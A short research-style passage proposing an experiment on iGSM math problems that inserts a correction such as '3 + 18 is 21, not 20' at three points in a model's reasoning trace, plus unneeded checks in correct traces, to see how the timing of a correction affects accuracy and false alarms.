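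Researchers could test the effect of timing on iGSM problems. In the salt-marsh trace, they could insert the sentence "3 + 18 is 21, not 20" straight after the faulty sum, after the first step that uses it, or after the answer, and let the model continue each time. They could also insert a true but unnecessary check at the same three points in correct traces, to measure false alarms and the effect of the interruption. If the model reached the right answer equally often from all three points, the timing of a correction would affect only the amount of work. If accuracy fell as the correction came later, researchers could then examine whether the model had ignored the correction or had accepted it but failed to update the steps that depended on the old number.
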